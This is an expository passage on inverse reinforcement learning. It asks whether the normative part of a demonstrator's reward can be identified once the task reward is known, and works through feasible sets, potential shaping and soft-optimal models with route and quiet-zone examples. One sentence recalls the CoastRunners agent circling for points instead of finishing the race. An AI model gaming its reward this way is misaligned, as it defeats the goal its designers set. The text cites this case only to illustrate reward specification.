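# Identifiability of a residual normative reward when the task reward is known

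## What is a residual normative reward, and when is the task reward known?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour. An observer watches a demonstrator, which may be a person or a program, and looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good way of collecting reward. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. The method suits activities that people can perform but cannot easily specify. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where a driver balances many aims and would struggle to write down how to weigh them against each other.

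Often the observer already knows part of the reward that explains someone's behaviour. A driver wants to reach an address or get into a parking space, and the reward for doing so is easy to state. The same driver also gives way to pedestrians and leaves room for other cars. The residual normative reward, or normative residual for short, is what must be added to the known task reward to explain the driver's behaviour.

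Whether behaviour determines this residual is a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Reward functions are almost never identifiable in this strict sense, so researchers call a reward identified up to some type of change if the data determine everything about it except changes of that type.

### The Markov decision process

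The usual model of a demonstrator's situation is the Markov decision process. When a driver is parallel parking, for example, a state describes the car's position and heading and the positions of the neighbouring cars at one moment. An action is a turn of the wheel or a press of a pedal. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and they depend only on the present state and the action. Wet asphalt changes the dynamics but not the driver's aims. The reward R(s, a) is the number the driver receives for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay.

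A policy π gives the driver's choice of action in every state, possibly as a set of probabilities. Its value is the expected discounted total of reward from a state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

Q^π(s, a) is the same total for a driver who takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The advantage of the action, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much better or worse it is to take a now and then follow π than to follow π from the start. For example, if the policy is to stop a metre short of the car behind, rolling back another half metre has a negative advantage if the risk of a scrape outweighs the room gained. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a positive advantage.

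Occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state, or on each state-action pair. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward, divided by 1 − γ. A reward on a state that the car never enters therefore adds nothing to the observed policy's total, although it may explain why the driver avoided that state.

Papers define the reward over states, state-action pairs, or whole transitions (s, a, s′). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses transitions. With transitions, one can raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing any policy, as long as the average stays the same. Using that average, R(s, a), as the reward removes this freedom.

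### Why one policy fits many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They called the trouble with this set degeneracy, because it is large. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards on states. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a the matrix for a driver who takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when

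(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

with the inequality holding in every state. The product P_a(I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the Q-values of action a, so the condition requires the demonstrated action to have a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. Each inequality is linear in R. The rewards that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides, and nothing in the behaviour favours one point of that region over another.

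R = 0 always lies in the region because it reduces every inequality to 0 ≥ 0. Any constant reward lies there too. A driver who earns the same reward whatever happens has no reason to prefer one manoeuvre to another, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh note that no sequence of experiments can rule out the zero reward. They add that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent would have to be wrong about other agents, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with real preferences.

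Less trivial rewards fit just as well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a reward that is positive for the action the demonstrator takes in each state and zero for all others. Any positive value will do. For the parking car, this rewards doing whatever the driver did, which explains the demonstration perfectly but contains no information about parking. Ng and Russell's remedy was to select, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. This gives a definite answer that a computer can find efficiently, but the answer is definite because of the selection rule, not the driver's behaviour.

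### Dividing the reward in two

The normative residual enters when the observer writes the demonstrator's total reward as a sum,

R = R_T + R_N,

where R_T is the known task reward and R_N the unknown residual. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in this form, and the parking car is their example. R_T rewards the car for completing the parallel park. R_N stands for the principles of good driving, such as courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles, which are hard to spell out. A car that pursued R_T alone might park successfully and box in its neighbours.

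Amin and colleagues also give the example of a working day. A person fetches coffee, drives to the office and deals with colleagues. Each activity has its own goal, but the person brings the same concerns to all of them: health, financial well-being, and not violating moral and legal principles. They therefore let R_T vary from task to task and hold R_N fixed. This is much of the decomposition's appeal, because a residual learned while the car parks should still apply when it changes lanes. However, they consider the residual impossible to identify from a single task, and their positive theorems all concern learners who see several tasks.

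Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, arrive at the same sum in robotics. Their household robot takes out the garbage and mops floors. A computer-vision model can check whether the floor is clean, so they regard the task reward as fairly simple to build. The remainder, which they call the common-sense reward, covers safe movement, careful handling of delicate objects, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. A sum suits such considerations because they are matters of degree. For example, a small penalty for wasted electricity discourages waste without forbidding the robot to use electricity.

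Adding the two parts with fixed weights is still an assumption. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give each norm its own reward function, separate from the domain task's, and weight all of these rewards according to context. For example, a privacy norm is active when a domestic robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present, but not when it is in the kitchen. The weights sum to one, so an active norm reduces the task's weight. They also learn the task's reward from the demonstrations together with the norms, which makes their problem harder than the one where R_T is known.

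### When the task reward is really known

An observer who knows R_T may have a formula for the task, or may also know that the demonstrator is pursuing that formula. Subtracting R_T leaves R_N only when the observer has the second kind of knowledge.

Both conditions hold when the demonstrator is a program and the observer has its code. Glazer and colleagues, for example, took robot-arm tasks such as closing a drawer from Meta-world, a benchmark that supplies a reward function for each task, and wrote two simple common-sense rewards of their own. One rewarded moving a chosen point on the arm at a target speed, and the other rewarded actions of a target size. They then trained the expert on the sum. The decomposition is therefore true of the expert by construction, and the experimenters can compare the residual the learner finds with the one they put in.

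A scored game supplies an equally exact formula, but it is less certain that the formula describes the player's reward. Glazer and colleagues recall the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled endlessly, hitting the same targets and never finishing the race, because doing so earned points. For this agent the score is R_T. A human player who steers for the finishing line and ignores the targets probably wants to win the race. An observer who subtracted the score from that player's reward would have to count the wish to win as part of the residual.

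When the demonstrator is a firm, the corresponding candidate is profit, and the firm's environmental or social commitments might be inferred from the profit it gives up. Profit counts as a known task reward only to the extent that someone has measured it independently of the firm's choices. Accounts record much of it, but economists often have to estimate parts of the profit function from the same behaviour they want to explain. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, show that the standard datasets do not separately identify three components of profit: the fixed cost of staying in a market, the cost of entering it and the scrap value on leaving it.

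When people do ordinary tasks, the observer mostly stipulates R_T. A camera can confirm that a floor is clean, which gives a usable reward for a robot, but this doesn't show that the person who demonstrated the mopping cared only about the clean floor and not about other parts of the task, such as finishing before lunch. Amin and colleagues assume that the learner knows every quantity that specifies the task. If the observer uses R_T + E when the demonstrator's task reward is R_T, subtracting it from the total reward leaves R_N − E. The supposed norm then includes the error with its sign reversed, which is one reason to doubt that everything left over is normative.

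### Three routes and two demonstrators

Suppose a driver can reach the same destination by route A, B or C. The task rewards are 10, 7 and 0, and mostly reflect time saved. A norm subtracts 5 from the reward for route A, which cuts through a quiet residential street, and leaves the other two unchanged. The driver chooses once and the trip ends, so the Q-value of each route is just its total reward.

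| Route | Task reward R_T | Residual R_N | Total R | Exactly optimal driver | Soft-optimal driver, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | 5 | never | 11.9% of trips |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | always | 88.0% of trips |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | never | 0.1% of trips |

An exactly optimal demonstrator always takes a best action. This driver takes B on every trip, but would have taken A without the norm. Such a demonstrator typically shows only one action in each state, and Cao and colleagues conclude that this reveals very little about the underlying reward. The observer learns which action is best, but not how much better it is than the alternatives.

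A soft-optimal demonstrator takes better actions more often and every action sometimes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where the rationality parameter β fixes how sharply the demonstrator favours better actions. In problems with more than one step the Q-value has a special form:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ(s′, b)) ].

The logarithm replaces the value of the best next action, which an exactly optimal planner would use. It exceeds that value by at most (1/β) log n when there are n actions, so a state with several good options is worth more than a state with one. The excess is the value of future randomness, because the formula describes an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by 1/β. The agent approaches exact optimality as β grows and the bonus shrinks, and it chooses almost at random as β falls towards zero. At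 β = 0.5, the driver in the example would take A on 26% of trips.

Some authors, including Guo and colleagues, use a closely related model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the demonstrator errs now but evaluates each action as if all its later choices will be perfect. The difference matters little for identifiability, because Skalse and colleagues prove that, once β is given, both kinds of policy determine the reward up to the same changes. They also show that these changes are a subset of those that an exactly optimal policy leaves open, so a noisy demonstrator can be more informative than an optimal one.

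Under exact optimality, a constant reward fits any behavior. But a soft-optimal demonstrator with a constant reward would choose uniformly at random, so a constant reward can't explain a driver who takes B on 88% of trips. For this reason, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the common impression that inverse reinforcement learning is always hopeless. They also show that soft optimality doesn't always help. In one of their examples, a single state carries 10 more reward than the rest, but the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. The soft-optimal agent therefore acts at random, as it would with a constant reward.

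Real people fit neither description well. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of all the standard models, which in effect assume that people are optimal apart from some noise. The observer still has to choose a model, and the choice affects the inferred norm. Suppose a driver takes A on 12% of trips and B on the other 88%, and the observer assumes that no norm bears on B. An exactly optimal driver uses both routes only when they are equally good, so under that model the norm against A is worth exactly 3. If the driver is instead soft-optimal with β = 1, the same trips imply that the norm is worth 5.

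## What does subtracting the known task reward leave undetermined?

An observer needs the total reward to subtract R_T from it, but demonstrations supply only a set of candidates. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this set, called the feasible set, as all the objectives that the demonstrator may be pursuing. Knowing R_T doesn't narrow the set without further assumptions about the residual reward.

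### The shift argument

Let F be the set of total rewards that explain the behaviour. A residual R_N is feasible when R_T + R_N belongs to F, so the feasible residual set is

{ R − R_T : R in F } = F − R_T.

By definition, each total reward in F corresponds to exactly one feasible residual, and vice versa. Subtracting R_T therefore shifts the whole set without changing its size or shape. Two total rewards that differ by some function yield residuals that differ by the same function, so any ambiguity in the total reward is also an ambiguity in the norm.

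The argument holds only if R_N is unrestricted, but it works for any model of the demonstrator in which behaviour depends only on the total reward. For example, *Reward Compatibility* also defines a feasible set for experts who fall short of the optimum by an amount within a known range. Subtracting the known R_T shifts that set in the same way.

### The residual that cancels the task

The zero reward always belongs to F when the demonstrator is exactly optimal. The matching residual is R_N = −R_T, which is −10 for route A, −7 for B and 0 for C, and exactly cancels each route's task reward. If an engineer added this supposed norm to the reward for a new task, it would penalise a robot for accomplishing the old one.

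Excluding ties does not solve the problem. Cao and colleagues describe a reward that is positive for whatever the demonstrator does and zero for everything else, which makes the observed behaviour the only optimal one. Subtracting R_T from it gives a residual that cancels the task reward and rewards the driver for imitating the demonstration. If the reward for imitation is 1, the residual is −10 for A, −6 for B and 0 for C. Adding R_T back gives a total of 1 for B and 0 for A and C.

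The observer can rule out a norm that mirrors the task reward so closely only by assuming that no sensible norm would do so. This assumption about R_N is reasonable, but neither the demonstrations nor the formula for R_T supports it.

### Conditions on the residual

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for a residual to be feasible. Their expert collects a known reward while respecting an unknown safety constraint, and they use the name reward correction for whatever one must add to the known reward to make the expert optimal. Let Q and V be the values of the observed policy π under the total reward R_T + R_N. A correction is feasible exactly when, in every state s,

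Q(s, a) = V(s) for each action a that the demonstrator takes,

Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for each action a that the demonstrator never takes.

These are the ordinary conditions for optimality, applied to a sum.

The two parts of the reward separate because value is linear in the reward when the policy stays the same. The policy's value under R_T + R_N is its value under R_T plus its value under R_N, and advantages add up in the same way. Let A_T be the advantage of an action under the task reward alone and A_N its advantage under the residual alone, both for the observed policy. The second condition becomes A_T(s, a) + A_N(s, a) ≤ 0, or

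A_N(s, a) ≤ −A_T(s, a) for each action not taken,

with equality for each action taken. Yue and colleagues derive this form in an appendix. It would fail for the values of optimal policies, because adding R_N generally changes which policy is optimal.

An untaken action with a positive task advantage would have served the task better than the demonstrator's behaviour, so the residual must penalise it by at least that advantage. If the task advantage is negative, the residual may even favour the action, up to a limit. The observer therefore learns least about norms on actions that were already bad for the task.

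The equalities add no information when the demonstrator takes only one action in each state. The policy always takes that action, so the action's advantage over the policy is zero under any reward. The equalities become informative when an exactly optimal demonstrator uses several actions in one state, because the residual must then exactly offset any differences between those actions' advantages under the task reward.

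One can also describe the feasible residuals by a formula that generates all of them. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give such a formula for total rewards in tasks of fixed length, and Yue and colleagues give one for corrections in the discounted case. Their formula contains two value terms, but one of them is arbitrary and can absorb the other, which leaves

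R_N(s, a) = −R_T(s, a) − ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Here ζ is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the rest, while V is any function of states. The last two terms are a form of potential shaping, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. R_T appears only as a fixed offset, so an observer who knew nothing about the task would have the same freedom to choose ζ and V.

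Yue and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to estimate the set of corrections. Their bound is four times the corresponding bound for total rewards, so knowing the task reward doesn't lower it. The factor of four comes from their proof, which bounds the two value terms separately. Shifting both the true set and the estimated set by the same R_T leaves the distance between them unchanged, so neither problem is inherently harder. They separate the correction so that an engineer can add it to the reward of a new task.

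### The routes and a small grid

The driver who always takes B could have had 10 from A and would have had 0 from C. Compared with B, the task advantage of A is 3 and that of C is −7. Each trip ends after one choice, so the conditions are simply

R_N(A) − R_N(B) ≤ −3 and R_N(C) − R_N(B) ≤ 7.

The normative reward for A must be at least 3 task units lower than for B. The true difference is 5, but the driver would make the same choice if it were 3.1 or 1,000. All of the following residuals satisfy both conditions.

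| Residual | A | B | C | Total rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true norm | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5, 7, 0 |
| The smallest sufficient penalty on A | −3 | 0 | 0 | 7, 7, 0 |
| A cancelled task | −10 | −7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A bonus for B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10, 11, 0 |
| A near-ban on A and a bonus for C | −1,000 | 0 | 6 | −990, 7, 6 |

The bonus for B includes no penalty for the residential street. The last row includes a strong preference for C, which has no effect because C is so bad for the task.

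Yue and colleagues give a similar example with two paths worth 2 and 1, where the expert takes the lower-reward path because the other crosses an unsafe state. A correction of −1 − η on that state explains the choice for every positive η. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression for a learned penalty. In both cases the 1 comes from the task rewards, but the observer has to choose η.

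In problems with several steps, the minimum penalty also depends on how the demonstrator discounts the future. Yue and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.7, in which an agent crosses a grid of two columns and five rows from one corner to a goal worth 10. A forbidden cell lies on the direct path. From the cell before it, the direct path is worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9, and a detour that takes two more steps is worth 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.401. Their penalty of 3 for entering the forbidden cell reduces the value of the direct path to 1.9, which makes the detour better.

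Any penalty of at least 4.9 − 2.401 = 2.499 would have explained the detour. With γ = 0.99, the minimum is only 0.195, because a patient agent loses little by arriving two steps later. The forbidden cell is equally forbidden in both cases. The bound measures how much return the demonstrator gave up by taking the detour, so a detour that gives up little return provides weak evidence about the norm, however serious the norm is.

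### What a soft-optimal demonstrator adds

A soft-optimal driver sometimes takes A, and the frequency of those trips shows how much worse A is than B. If V now denotes the soft value, which includes the value of future randomness, the policy satisfies

(1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Replacing Q(s, a) with R_T(s, a) + R_N(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

R_N(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) − R_T(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

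Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for total rewards. They show that for every function V, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has V as its soft value. Subtracting R_T extends this result to residuals, so when β is known, the feasible residuals are (1/β) log π − R_T plus any potential shaping term.

In the routes example with β = 1, the driver takes A on 11.9% of trips and B on 88.0%. The logarithm of the ratio is −2, so A's total reward is 2 below B's. A's task reward is 3 above B's, so the norm must lower A's reward by 5 relative to B's. C's total reward and task reward are both 7 below B's, so the norm adds the same reward to B and C. The residual is therefore −5 for A and 0 for B and C, up to a constant added to all three. A residual that cancels the task reward, making the total reward constant, is no longer feasible.

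A problem with 100 states and four actions generally has 400 unknown rewards. A soft-optimal policy provides three independent probabilities per state, or 300 equations, which leaves 100 free numbers, one value of V for each state. Cao and colleagues make this count, and subtracting R_T does not change it. An exactly optimal policy with one action per state instead provides 300 inequalities, which narrow the set of possible rewards but do not reduce its dimension, so all 400 numbers can still vary.

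Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the inequalities become equalities. If a demonstrator never takes an action, the observer can lower its reward without changing the behaviour, since its probability is already zero. If the demonstrator sometimes takes the action, a lower reward would make it rarer and change the demonstrations. A soft-optimal demonstrator sometimes takes every action, so the observer can't lower any action's reward in this way.

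They also show that a preference for spreading one's choices isn't enough to make reward differences recoverable. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between actions worth 0 and 2. With the entropy bonus of the soft-optimal model, it takes the first action 12% of the time, and an observer can recover the difference of 2. With a bonus based on squared probabilities, it never takes the first action, so the observer can't tell whether that action's reward is 0 or −1,000. The entropy bonus prevents this because the marginal gain from making an action more likely grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

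The equalities therefore depend on a specific account of the demonstrator's randomness. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe another, common in economics, in which people choose the best option given circumstances that the analyst can't see. A driver may take A because the radio has reported an accident on B. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts predict identical behaviour when the hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. We can't tell from the trips which account is true, but we infer the same norm under either. If the distribution were different, 11.9% could correspond to a difference other than 2, and the inferred norm would change with it.

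A good fit does not show that the model is correct either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some probability can be explained this way, and that the implied reward need not be the agent's own if the agent chooses in some other way. A good fit also does not confirm the assumed value of β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that soft-optimal behaviour depends on the reward only through its product with β. An observer who assumed β = 2 for the driver above would infer a norm of 4 instead of 5.

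Because V can be chosen freely, the residual can again cancel the task reward. If V is zero everywhere, the residual is (1/β) log π − R_T, which removes the task reward and rewards each action according to how often the demonstrator takes it. For the single choice of route, this differs from the true norm only by a constant. For the parking car, it would replace the reward for completing the manoeuvre with a reward for the driver's usual turns of the wheel. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward is also undetermined in situations the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

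### What the task reward does reveal

Knowing R_T lets the observer check whether a norm is needed to explain the behaviour. The residual R_N = 0 is feasible exactly when the behaviour is optimal for the task. A driver who always took A would give no sign of a norm, though one might exist. The driver who always takes B gives up 3 units of task reward, so an observer who trusts R_T and assumes exact optimality must add a nonzero R_N. R_T also supplies a unit of measurement. If the task reward counts minutes saved, the norm must outweigh the three minutes the driver loses per trip.

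Knowing R_T becomes more useful once the observer restricts the residual. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that restricting the reward to a class keeps only the part of the feasible set that lies inside the class. The set's position now matters, because moving the set changes which part lies inside. Suppose an observer who doesn't know R_T assumes that the total reward is zero except on A. This observer learns from the choice of B only that the reward of A is not positive. An observer who knows R_T and assumes that the residual is zero except on A learns that the penalty on A is at least 3. This assumption also rules out the cancelled task, which isn't zero on B.

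The same lower bound follows from the weaker assumption that norms only penalise. The residual of B is then at most zero, so the residual of A is at most −3. This assumption still allows the cancelled task, which consists entirely of penalties if the task reward is never negative. The bound also extends to problems with several steps. If no residual reward is positive, the inequality for advantages implies that the expected discounted penalties after a rejected action total at least that action's task advantage, though the observer may not know which later step incurs them.

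Allowing for mistakes lowers the bound. If the driver may fall short of the best route by up to 1 unit, the penalty on A need only be 2. If the driver is instead soft-optimal and β is known, assuming that the norm concerns only A fixes the free constant and so identifies the penalty exactly.

These figures depend on the default being right. Suppose the driver values the view along route B at 2 units, which the task reward omits. The residual of B is then 2, and an exactly optimal driver would choose B if the penalty on A were only 1. An observer who assumed that B had no residual would still report a penalty of at least 3.

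## Can potential shaping be removed from the residual?

The residuals that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known β differ only by potential shaping, while those that fit an exactly optimal demonstrator can also differ in other ways. A shaping term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied such terms because engineers wanted to give learning programs extra rewards for progress without changing what the programs finally learn to do. Because shaping preserves behaviour in this way, an observer of norms can see identical behaviour from two different norms.

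### Why shaping does not show in behaviour

Suppose a driver passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping terms along the way add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded, the γ^T term goes to zero as T grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the driver takes. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) interprets shaping as a gradient, by analogy with potentials in physics. A walker's net climb likewise depends only on where the walk starts and ends. For trips that end, the potential of the final state must be zero, and Skalse and colleagues include this condition in their definition.

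Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from state s by −Φ(s). It changes the Q-values of all actions in s by the same amount, so advantages and optimal policies stay the same. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas et al., 2022) proves the corresponding result for soft-optimal agents. These agents' choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, which shaping doesn't change. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help the observer either, because a policy that falls 1 unit short of the best one still falls 1 unit short after shaping.

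The converse, as Adamczyk and colleagues summarise it, is that shaping terms are the only additions that preserve optimal policies. This is right for additions that must preserve them under any dynamics. In a single fixed environment, as Cao and colleagues point out, a policy can also remain exactly optimal under other changes, such as a heavier penalty on route A.

The cancellation does not depend on which reward the shaping term is added to. Let F be a shaping term and R_T′ any new task reward. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, R_T′ + R_N and R_T′ + R_N + F produce the same behaviour. Watching the driver deliver parcels, collect children from school and look for parking would therefore not reveal F, and neither would any other set of tasks. For the same reason, an engineer who adds R_N + F to a new task reward in the same environment gets a robot that behaves exactly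 as it would with the true R_N.

### A charge for entering a quiet zone

Suppose a driver's norm gives a reward of −9 each time the car enters a quiet zone, and 0 for staying in the zone, leaving it or driving elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.9. Let the potential be 10 inside the zone and 0 outside. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to entering, 9 − 10 = −1 to each step that begins and ends inside, and −10 to leaving. The resulting norm gives 0 for entering, −1 for each step that begins and ends inside, and −10 for leaving.

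To compare the two norms, count discounting from the step on which the car enters. A driver who then spends k steps inside and leaves pays, under the stay-and-leave norm,

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^k + 10 × 0.9^(k+1) = 9(1 − 0.9^k) + 9 × 0.9^k = 9.

The total equals the entry charge, however long the stay lasts. With γ = 0.5, the same charges add up to 1 + 4 × 0.5^k, which falls as the stay gets longer.

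| Steps spent inside, k | Staying, γ = 0.9 | Leaving, γ = 0.9 | Total, γ = 0.9 | Total, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 8.10 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 5.31 | 9 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 7.91 | 1.09 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Never leaves | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

An entry charge of 9 subtracts 9 from the value of entering the zone at either discount factor. A driver with γ = 0.5 who values a short cut through the zone at 6 would avoid the zone under the entry norm but drive through it under the stay-and-leave norm. At γ = 0.5, a stay-and-leave norm equivalent to the entry norm would have charges of 9 per step inside and 18 for leaving.

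The two norms also treat a resident, who starts inside the zone, differently. Under the entry norm, the resident owes nothing until the next return home. Under the stay-and-leave norm, the resident's charges total 10 whether the car leaves at once, later or never. An unavoidable charge doesn't affect conduct, so an observer would see the resident behave the same way under both norms. People would still see a large difference between the norms, because staying in the zone all day breaks a rule only under the stay-and-leave norm.

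The charge for leaving is essential to the equivalence. If staying cost 1 per step and leaving were free, a driver inside the zone would hurry out, whereas a driver who has paid an entry charge has no normative reason to hurry. More generally, let e, m and x be the charges for entering, for each step of staying and for leaving, with driving outside still free. A potential of c inside the zone changes them to e − γc, m + (1 − γ)c and x + c. Two combinations do not change:

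e + γx, the cost of entering and leaving on the next step,

m − (1 − γ)x, the cost of putting off departure by one step.

A soft-optimal driver's choices determine both numbers (9 and 0 in the example) but not the three separate charges. So behaviour cannot distinguish a rule against entering from a rule against being there combined with a suitable charge for leaving. Assuming that norms only penalise restricts c but does not determine it, because any c from 0 to 10 makes all three charges zero or more. One such set of charges is 4.5 for entering, 0.5 per step and 5 for leaving.

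### The same problem in markets

The quiet-zone problem also arises in economics, with a market in place of the zone and a firm in place of the driver. An economist who knows the firm's variable profit (its revenue minus the costs that depend on output) is like an observer who knows R_T. The unknown remainder consists of the entry cost, the fixed cost of each period in the market, and the scrap value on exit, which is a negative charge for leaving. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that standard data do not separate these three components.

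For example, suppose the firm's payments follow the same timing as the driver's charges and γ = 0.9. An entry cost of 40, a fixed cost of 3 and a scrap value of 10 lead to the same decisions as an entry cost of 31, a fixed cost of 4 and no scrap value. Entering and leaving on the next step costs 31 in both cases. Staying another period costs 4 in both cases, because the firm with a scrap value pays the fixed cost of 3 and loses 1 through discounting when it postpones collecting the 10.

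Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving, for the standard economic model of choice over time, that shaping is the only ambiguity. This ambiguity affects some forecasts but not others. Both sets of figures predict the same response to a subsidy for new entrants, which changes the known part of profit. Their predictions differ if the discount factor falls to 0.5, because entering and leaving on the next step would then cost 35 on one set and 31 on the other, and another period in the market would cost 8 on the first and 4 on the second.

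### Rewards on transitions and rewards on actions

Because the shaping terms cancel along every path, a shaping term written on transitions (s, a, s′) remains a shaping term under any dynamics, as long as γ stays the same. Observers who write the residual on state-action pairs instead, as Cao and colleagues do, average the shaping term over next states. It then becomes

γ Σ P(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

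where P(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator. If the probabilities change and the term stays the same, the cancellation fails.

Suppose a lane runs beside the quiet zone, and roadworks divert cars from the lane into the zone on half of all trips. Averaged over outcomes, the entry norm becomes a charge of 4.5 for taking the lane. The stay-and-leave norm imposes no charge for taking the lane, but its expected later charges are half of 9, or 4.5. The two norms are equivalent while the roadworks last. The following table gives the expected total charge for taking the lane when the chance of a diversion changes and γ stays at 0.9.

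| Chance of entering the zone | Either norm, written on transitions | Entry norm, averaged | Stay-and-leave norm, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as observed | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |

When the roadworks end, the averaged entry norm still penalises drivers for taking a lane that no longer leads into the zone. This happens because averaging attached the penalty to the choice of lane instead of to entering the zone.

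Defining the residual on transitions would avoid this error if the observer knew how to divide the average among the outcomes. The observer can't infer that division from behaviour, because behaviour depends only on the average. A perverse norm that penalised drivers by 9 for taking the lane and missing the zone would also average 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever new dynamics differ from the old, dividing the old average differently can give an action any new average. Demonstrations in one environment therefore determine a residual on state-action pairs up to shaping, but that residual may not suit another environment, and the demonstrations don't determine the residual on transitions that would suit it.

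If the observer assumes that the norm penalizes only crossing the boundary, the average penalty of 4.5 at a 50% chance of crossing implies a penalty of 9 per crossing. This assumption determines how the penalty is divided among outcomes, but it does not remove the shaping. Demonstrations under a different discount factor can reveal a shaping term defined on transitions, but demonstrations under different dynamics cannot. Different dynamics help only if the norm really applies to state-action pairs, so that its penalties stay the same when the outcomes of actions change.

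### Norms that attach only to states

One way to exclude shaping is to assume that the norm depends only on the state. A shaping term usually depends on the action too, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. Adding one to a state-only norm therefore usually makes the result depend on the action. The assumption is needed only for R_N. The task reward may depend on actions, since the observer subtracts it first.

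Cao and colleagues work out when such an assumption is sufficient. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. In deterministic environments, a soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward up to an additive constant exactly when all states are linked. The same holds in random environments if, at every state, the number of actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities equals the number of possible next states. Having actions with different outcomes isn't enough. If one action leads for certain to a state with potential 10, and another leads with equal chance to a state with potential 0 or one with potential 20, the average potential is 10 for both, so the shaping term is the same whichever of the two actions is taken.

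The observer can test the assumption. A state-only residual exists only if a single function V satisfies, for every state s and action a,

(1/β)[log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] − [R_T(s, a) − R_T(s, a₀)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a₀)]V(s′),

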